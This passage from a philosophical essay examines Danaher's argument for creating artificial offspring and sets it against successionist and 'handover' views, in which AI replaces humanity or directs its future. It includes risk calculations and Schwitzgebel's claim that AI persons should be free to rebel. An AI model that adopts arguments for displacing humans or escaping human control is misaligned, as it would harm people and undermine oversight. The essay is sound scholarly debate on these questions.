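The most serious risk is that artificial offspring might destroy us. Danaher says that humanity should proceed carefully, and that we can develop artificial offspring gradually because we can already reproduce biologically. He doesn't say how much risk would be too much.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the two lines survive or fail independently and that the biological line has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but that the artificial line now has a 50 per cent chance (all the numbers are illustrative). The chance that at least one line survives is then 90 per cent, which should be compared with the 80 per cent chance of survival with the biological line alone.

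If building the artificial line brings a risk r of destroying both lines, the project breaks even when 0.9 × (1 − r) = 0.8, which makes r about 11 per cent. If the risk threatens only the biological line, the machines might still survive. The chance that at least one line survives is then 0.9 − 0.4r, and the project breaks even at a risk of 25 per cent.

These limits change a lot with the assumptions:

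| Assumptions | Break-even risk of destroying both lines | Break-even risk of destroying only humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity 80%, machines 50% | 11% | 25% |
| Humanity 95%, machines 50% | 3% | 5% |
| Humanity 80%, machines 50%, but a future with only machines counts half as much | 6% | 8% |

The safer humanity already is, the less risk is worth taking to create artificial offspring as a backup. The backup also adds little if whatever destroyed humanity would probably destroy the machines too.

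The 25 per cent limit is too high in any case, because it depends on treating a future in which our successors have wiped out our descendants as being as good a collective afterlife as any other. Few people would find meaning in their work from knowing that their grandchildren's killers would continue it. If such a future counts for nothing, the limit drops back to 11 per cent. Even that leaves out the deaths of the people alive at the time, which would be a terrible loss regardless of their effect on the meaning of our lives.

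### Why make a person you may not use?

Balistreri, one of the few philosophers to respond directly to Danaher's paper, asks why anyone would build artificial persons. We build robots because they are useful, but a person has rights, so we could not own one or make it work for us.

Danaher says in *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that we might create artificial people to secure a longer collective afterlife, whatever those people chose to do. But creating them for this reason may also be a way of using them. Balistreri says it would be wrong to bring humans into the world merely to benefit intelligent machines, and by the same reasoning it would be wrong to create machines merely to make human lives more meaningful. Danaher can avoid this objection if the makers also care about the machines for the machines' own sake, as parents usually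 do with children they had partly for selfish reasons.

Balistreri also doubts that people would want robotic children. Many prefer a child who is genetically theirs to one conceived with a donor's sperm or eggs, and a robot would not even be human. A machine that could look after itself from its first day would have little reason to become attached to its parents. He accepts that some people might still want one because it would be hardy and repairable, and that governments might pay them to raise it.

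The artificial offspring Danaher proposes need not be anyone's children, so a public project could produce them without any would-be parents. The lack of attachment to them is a bigger problem if Scheffler is right that we care about humanity's future partly because we are attached to humanity. Balistreri suggests building robots that grow up slowly, by moving their memories into increasingly adult bodies. That might help people become attached to them, but it would bring back the long dependence on parents that Danaher hoped to avoid.

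Balistreri wrongly credits Danaher with an argument from procreative beneficence, Julian Savulescu's principle that people who want a child should have the one they expect to have the best life. If a robot would be happier and healthier than any human child, the principle seems to require having the robot, and Balistreri concludes that people who follow it should eventually leave the world to machines. He rejects the principle as too demanding on parents. The argument he attributes to Danaher does not appear in Danaher's accepted manuscript or in the abstract of the published article.

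Danaher comes closest to an argument from procreative beneficence when he uses Benatar to argue that machines would suffer less. Teo (2025) argues in *From Abstinence to Assistance* that taking anti-natalism seriously gives us reasons to accept procreative beneficence, so someone could build such an argument from Danaher's points. It would still differ from Danaher's own argument, which concerns the meaning of our lives rather than the welfare of the offspring.

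### Successors who are free to disagree

Balistreri's question about values poses the biggest problem for step 4. He thinks programming a person's values would be wrong because the person could then never choose how to live. He accepts education because an educated person can question and reject what they learned. He says that if we could not influence intelligent machines through education, we might have to avoid making them persons at all.

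In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher discusses Maciej Musiał's argument, which follows Jürgen Habermas, that a designed person cannot be the author of their own life. On this view, children can object when their parents impose hopes on them, whereas a designed person has those hopes built in. Danaher replies that genes and upbringing also shape us without our consent, so ordinary people are no more self-made. He concedes that it may be wrong to create a person for a very specific end, such as doing the ironing. He thinks the worry goes away if the designers aim at greater intelligence, foresight and imagination, and leave the person to decide what a good life is. He adds that people who disliked their design could probably have themselves reprogrammed.

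This view of how to treat artificial people is appealing, but it weakens the case for relying on them as successors. Danaher's argument requires beings who care about what we care about and are willing to continue our projects. If their makers leave them free to choose, they may choose something else, and if they can easily have themselves reprogrammed, a change of mind could be complete and permanent. If their makers prevent this, the projects are safer but the offspring are less free. Danaher could say that continuing human science and art is a much broader purpose than ironing and leaves room for a life of one's own, but someone else would still have chosen that purpose.

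Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, defends the freedom of artificial persons more strongly, though he is not responding to Danaher specifically. His example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is devoted to a human girl and perfectly content. Schwitzgebel thinks creating someone like Klara would be an atrocity, because she cannot value herself as an equal. He holds that a person with proper self-respect must be able to put their own interests first, and to rebel if others oppress them badly enough. In earlier work with Mara Garza, he argued that artificial persons should also have a long period of development to explore their values and perhaps reject ours.

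Klara's problem is that she is servile, and artificial offspring who loved mathematics as much as we do would not be. Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore a weaker objection to giving them our interests than to guaranteeing their obedience. But guaranteed obedience is what would make them safe, so if he is right, their makers would be wrong to eliminate the risk of rebellion, even if they knew how.

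Suppose the artificial line in the earlier example still has a 50 per cent chance of surviving but, if it survives, only a 60 per cent chance of keeping enough of our projects to count as a collective afterlife. Its chance of success is then 30 per cent. The chance that at least one line succeeds falls from 90 per cent to 86, and the greatest acceptable risk of destroying both lines falls from 11 per cent to 7. Giving the machines freedom might also increase that risk, though mistreated machines without freedom could be dangerous too.

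Danaher's best response is that human children are also free to reject our projects, and we rely on them anyway. Most people grow up to care about many of the things their parents cared about, and it may be enough if artificial offspring are about as likely to do so. But human generations also share bodies, needs and a long childhood, which probably help to keep their values similar. Artificial offspring might share none of these with us. If they lasted ten thousand years, they would be more robust than us in one sense, but they would also have much longer to lose interest in our projects.

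## How the argument compares with the case for AI succeeding humanity

Danaher proposes creating artificial offspring without asking anyone to stop having children. Other writers hold that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the leading form of life, a view that journalists and critics now call successionism. These writers share several of Danaher's premises, so someone who accepts his argument may find it hard to reject successionism.

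### From Moravec to the "worthy successor"

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as our children thirty years before Danaher. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected them to inherit human culture and eventually displace the human race. He also described how people might move their own minds into computers. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (May 2026) opened with a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He said they could upload their consciousness instead. Nobody can do this yet, and uploading is meant to keep an existing person going, whereas the artificial offspring Danaher proposes would be new people.

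In the year that Danaher's paper went online, Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued for replacing humanity altogether. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human lives are far from the best possible. We age and fall ill, and evolution has left us with cruelty and with desires we cannot satisfy.
2. We will be able to build artificial beings that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we choose, without these faults.
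3. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to such beings instead of humans.
4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when it costs us comparatively little, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. So once we can build such beings, we should engineer humanity's extinction and give them our resources.

Shiller takes step 2 for granted and argues mainly for step 4. He begins with a principle that few people reject: we shouldn't benefit ourselves a little by doing far greater harm to later generations. For instance, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even if the people who suffered would never have existed otherwise. Someone could accept this and still deny that we must make the future better, on the grounds that harming is worse than failing to help. Shiller replies that when our choice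 determines who will exist, we don't make any particular person worse off. The rule against harm must then be a rule against choosing a lower overall level of well-being, and he sees no reason why it shouldn't also require us to choose a higher one.

He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each human generation being much smaller than the last. He doesn't say whether we have an obligation to do this, only that it would be "the good and decent thing". He also accepts that readers who find the conclusion absurd may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

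Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, have a much higher opinion of humanity. They hold that humans collectively have intrinsic value, and that if there is nothing of value beyond the earth, our extinction would be a loss on a cosmic scale. They want successors only as a fallback, in case a slow threat such as climate change or an incurable virus becomes unstoppable. Humanoid robots could then imitate particular people, as Klara learns to imitate a sick girl in Ishiguro's novel. The robots would learn from records of those people's memories, habits and tastes. People would disagree about which human traits to pass on, so Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting a machine-learning algorithm choose. They think that even unconscious robots would preserve part of what extinction would otherwise destroy, and might eventually restart biological life from its chemical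 components.

Erler objects in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that creating AI successors gives up on humanity too soon, because the same effort could go into preventing extinction. He is especially doubtful that successors would protect us against a rogue superintelligence. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of artificial successors might be able to stop one. Erler replies that such a network should then also be able to stop the superintelligence from wiping us out, so we would not need successors. He grants that prevention may fail and that ignoring the worst case could be irresponsible.

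Erler was not writing about Danaher, whose reason for building artificial offspring doesn't depend on an approaching disaster, but the objection still applies when the offspring serve as a backup. In the earlier example, the backup raised from 80 to 90 per cent the chance that at least one line survives. If spending the same money on vaccines and asteroid defence could raise humanity's own chance of survival above 90 per cent, that would be a better use of the money. It would also avoid the question of whether machines count as a collective afterlife.

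The AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella doesn't want successors merely as insurance. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he argues that the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind, and he finds it absurd that moral value should forever belong to creatures with opposable thumbs. David Shapiro (2026), in *"AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor."*, takes him to mean that we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. (Shapiro once believed something similar and now disagrees.)

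| | Whose good supplies the reason | Do humans continue? | How human-like must successors be? | How strong is the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher | People alive now | They can, alongside the machines | Similar values and outlook, with abilities near the human range | One reason among others |
| Shiller | The successors themselves | No, or only in token numbers | They need better lives than ours, and need not resemble us | A good thing to do, perhaps not a duty |
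| Lavazza and Vilaça | Humanity, whose value should outlast it | Yes, unless extinction becomes unavoidable | Very, since many would imitate particular people | A sensible fallback |
| Faggella | Moral value over the whole future | They step aside | Superior to us | A moral duty, on Shapiro's reading |

### What successionists could take from Danaher

Danaher thinks it implausible that our successors must belong to our species. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, says more bluntly that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He also compares AIs to children, whom no parent would want to fit with an off switch. This resemblance isn't evidence that Sutton or any other successionist got the idea from Danaher. Danaher also requires successors to share our outlook, so a brilliant machine that cared about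 nothing we care about would not satisfy him.

Danaher's argument would be more useful to Shiller. Shiller's principle supports replacement only if we lose comparatively little by it, so he has to address the worry that the last humans might be lonely and in despair. He says they need not be, because they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. If Scheffler is right about the infertile world, this reason is not enough. People in that world have each other's company too, and Scheffler doubts that robots to look after them would help much. A planned extinction might take much of the meaning out of the lives of everyone who saw it coming, which is a large loss.

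Danaher's argument would remove most of that loss if artificial offspring are as good a collective afterlife as children, because many of the last humans would still have successors to work for. The two papers combined would then make a better case for replacement than Shiller's alone. If artificial offspring would be only some consolation, which seems likelier, much of the loss remains. Shiller could still call it small compared with a utopia that lasts for countless generations, but then his principle would require almost any sacrifice from people alive now and lose much of its appeal.

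### Why keep both routes?

Danaher's premises don't require anyone to give up having biological children, even if creating artificial offspring is better, because humanity can do both unless one interferes with the other.

Shiller thinks humans and machines compete, because humans use resources that machines could use better. Danaher could accept this and still deny that machines should replace humans. On Shiller's view, every additional happy machine strengthens the case for replacement, so there is always a use for the land that the remaining humans occupy. On Danaher's view, the reason to create more machines runs out once the artificial line is secure enough to support the meaning of our present lives, because enlarging it further adds little or nothing to that meaning. This is probably the most important difference between the two arguments, and it doesn't depend on favoring humans over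 machines.

A reason to keep humans in particular is harder to find in Danaher's argument. Two lines of descent are safer than one, but the second could consist of machines with a different design, built in different factories. A better reason is that we know humans are conscious and may never be sure about machines, so relying on machines alone would be reckless. Danaher can't easily use this reason, because he dismisses the worry that robots might not be conscious. His points about the burdens of procreation also favour replacing humans.

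Danaher claims to have found only one reason among others for creating artificial offspring, so he can let reasons outside the argument outweigh it. Many people want children and have a right to have them, and many care about humanity for its own sake. His premises therefore don't support ending humanity, but they would give him little basis for objecting if people lost interest in continuing it.

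### The dispute of 2026

Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor", where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing. Samuel defines successionists as people who regard AI as our rightful heir and think it wrong to hold it back or even to align it with human values. Danaher is not a successionist by this definition, because the artificial offspring he proposes have to share many of our values. But he couldn't agree with Carson either, since a being with the mind of a person is not just a tool.

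Émile Torres (2026) complains in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label leaves out most of the people Torres is worried about. Successionists want to build machines that displace us. Torres thinks many more people in Silicon Valley want humans to turn themselves into a new species by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. In Torres's view, this would end humanity just as surely. Danaher's term "artificial offspring" covers both groups' successors, because he includes sufficiently enhanced humans.

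Torres doesn't discuss Danaher, but one of their arguments bears on his hope of keeping both routes. Torres distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace us from people who want the two to coexist, and argues that coexistence would not last. Humans would be useless but would still consume resources that the new species could use for other purposes, so Torres sees no reason why it would keep us around.

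This assumes that the successors would value us only for our usefulness. Most societies look after people who are too old or ill to work, and beings who shared our values would presumably do the same for us. The danger is greater if those values drift, or if the machines multiply so fast that even well-meaning ones come under pressure to use our land. Danaher's requirement of shared values is therefore his main defence against Torres's argument, and also the hardest part of his proposal to guarantee.

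The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks is more worried about utilitarians. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) attacks total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise the sum of well-being regardless of whose it is. If machines could get far more pleasure than humans from the same electricity, this theory would favour giving them everything. Hendrycks discusses a compromise by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which such machines receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest. He thinks it shows that utilitarians would choose the machines over humans if they had to. He also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professors are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

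The criticism fits Shiller fairly well, although he doesn't commit to any one theory of what we owe the future. It mostly doesn't apply to Danaher, who doesn't add up well-being and bases his argument on the lives of people who already exist. He might even find parts of Eigenism appealing. This is the alternative Hendrycks recommends, and it weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. Artificial offspring who grew out of our culture and carried on our work would have some connection to us, though probably less than our children have.

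Hendrycks also warns that people who would never endorse extinction may still accept a risk of it for the sake of something they value highly. This warning does apply to Danaher's argument, because he names no limit on the risk he would accept. The risk would also fall on many people who never agreed to it and who might not find machine successors consoling.

### Handing over control

By November the debate had moved to what people in AI call handover. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) distinguishes this from successionism. Successionists accept humanity's disappearance. Her example is the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts up a larger one, an image Elon Musk has also used. Supporters of handover want humanity to survive but would let a benevolent AI direct its future. The writer Scott Alexander, for example, would rather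 let a godlike AI choose its own direction and ours, if we were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that we would live comfortably in a civilisation whose course we no longer decided.

The leading AI companies do not present handover as their plan. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most of them know it is unpopular but have nothing better to offer. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports handover. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replies that readers can reasonably infer support for it from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

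Danaher wants successors who are at most slightly more capable than us, so his proposal doesn't involve handing power to a superintelligence. He could accept Mowshowitz's alternative and build only such successors. But Teslo's complaint might still apply in a milder form if, as Balistreri thinks possible, people chose to hand over government and research to machines that were better at them. Scheffler similarly doubted that we could see ourselves as having a place in the future of his imagined nonhuman species.

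Some people already dislike seeing machines take over things they care about. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) reacts against both Musk's remark and Alexander's proposal. He also mentions a friend who prompted Anthropic's model Claude for a couple of days and set a world record for a computer-assisted run of a Pokémon game that the friend had never run. The record improved, but it is not obvious that people who love such runs should be glad. One writer's reaction proves little, but Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, discusses a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans and concludes that Americans do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. The poll concerned utopias rather than successors, so it doesn't test Danaher's claim directly, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that "we" would welcome what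 he describes.

### Danaher on human obsolescence

In *Embracing Human Obsolescence* (2019), Danaher returned to the prospect of humans being surpassed. He was replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that gene editing could make each generation of enhanced children outdated by the next, like last year's smartphones. Danaher argued that AI and robotics threaten to make us obsolete much sooner, and that we should treat this as "an opportunity not a crisis".

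Danaher uses "obsolescence" to mean that machines do our work better than we can, and he expects people to go on living afterwards. He thinks it would be a disaster only if we valued people for what they produce, which he considers dehumanising. He would rather we built our lives around personal fulfilment, relationships and play. In 2016 he suggested that enhancing human abilities could keep us competitive with machines, but he later thought this unlikely to work because enhancement technologies were still basic and not improving fast. In his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he likewise prefers a future of games and other low-stakes pursuits to one in which people try to compete with machines by becoming cyborgs.

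The idea that a life doesn't have to be useful to be worth living gives Danaher a better answer to Torres than anything in the paper on offspring. If that is right, humans would keep their claim to a share of the world after machines overtook them, and successors who had learned the idea from humans would have a reason to respect that claim.

But it also weakens two parts of the earlier argument. Danaher had recommended artificial offspring partly because they would be tireless and make deeper discoveries. These productive virtues matter less if the best lives consist largely of friendship and play, which humans are already good at. The dependency thesis is also weaker, because Scheffler expected friendship to be among the things least affected in an infertile world. People who lived as Danaher recommended in 2019 would therefore lose less if nobody came after them, and would have less need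 of artificial offspring to make their lives meaningful.
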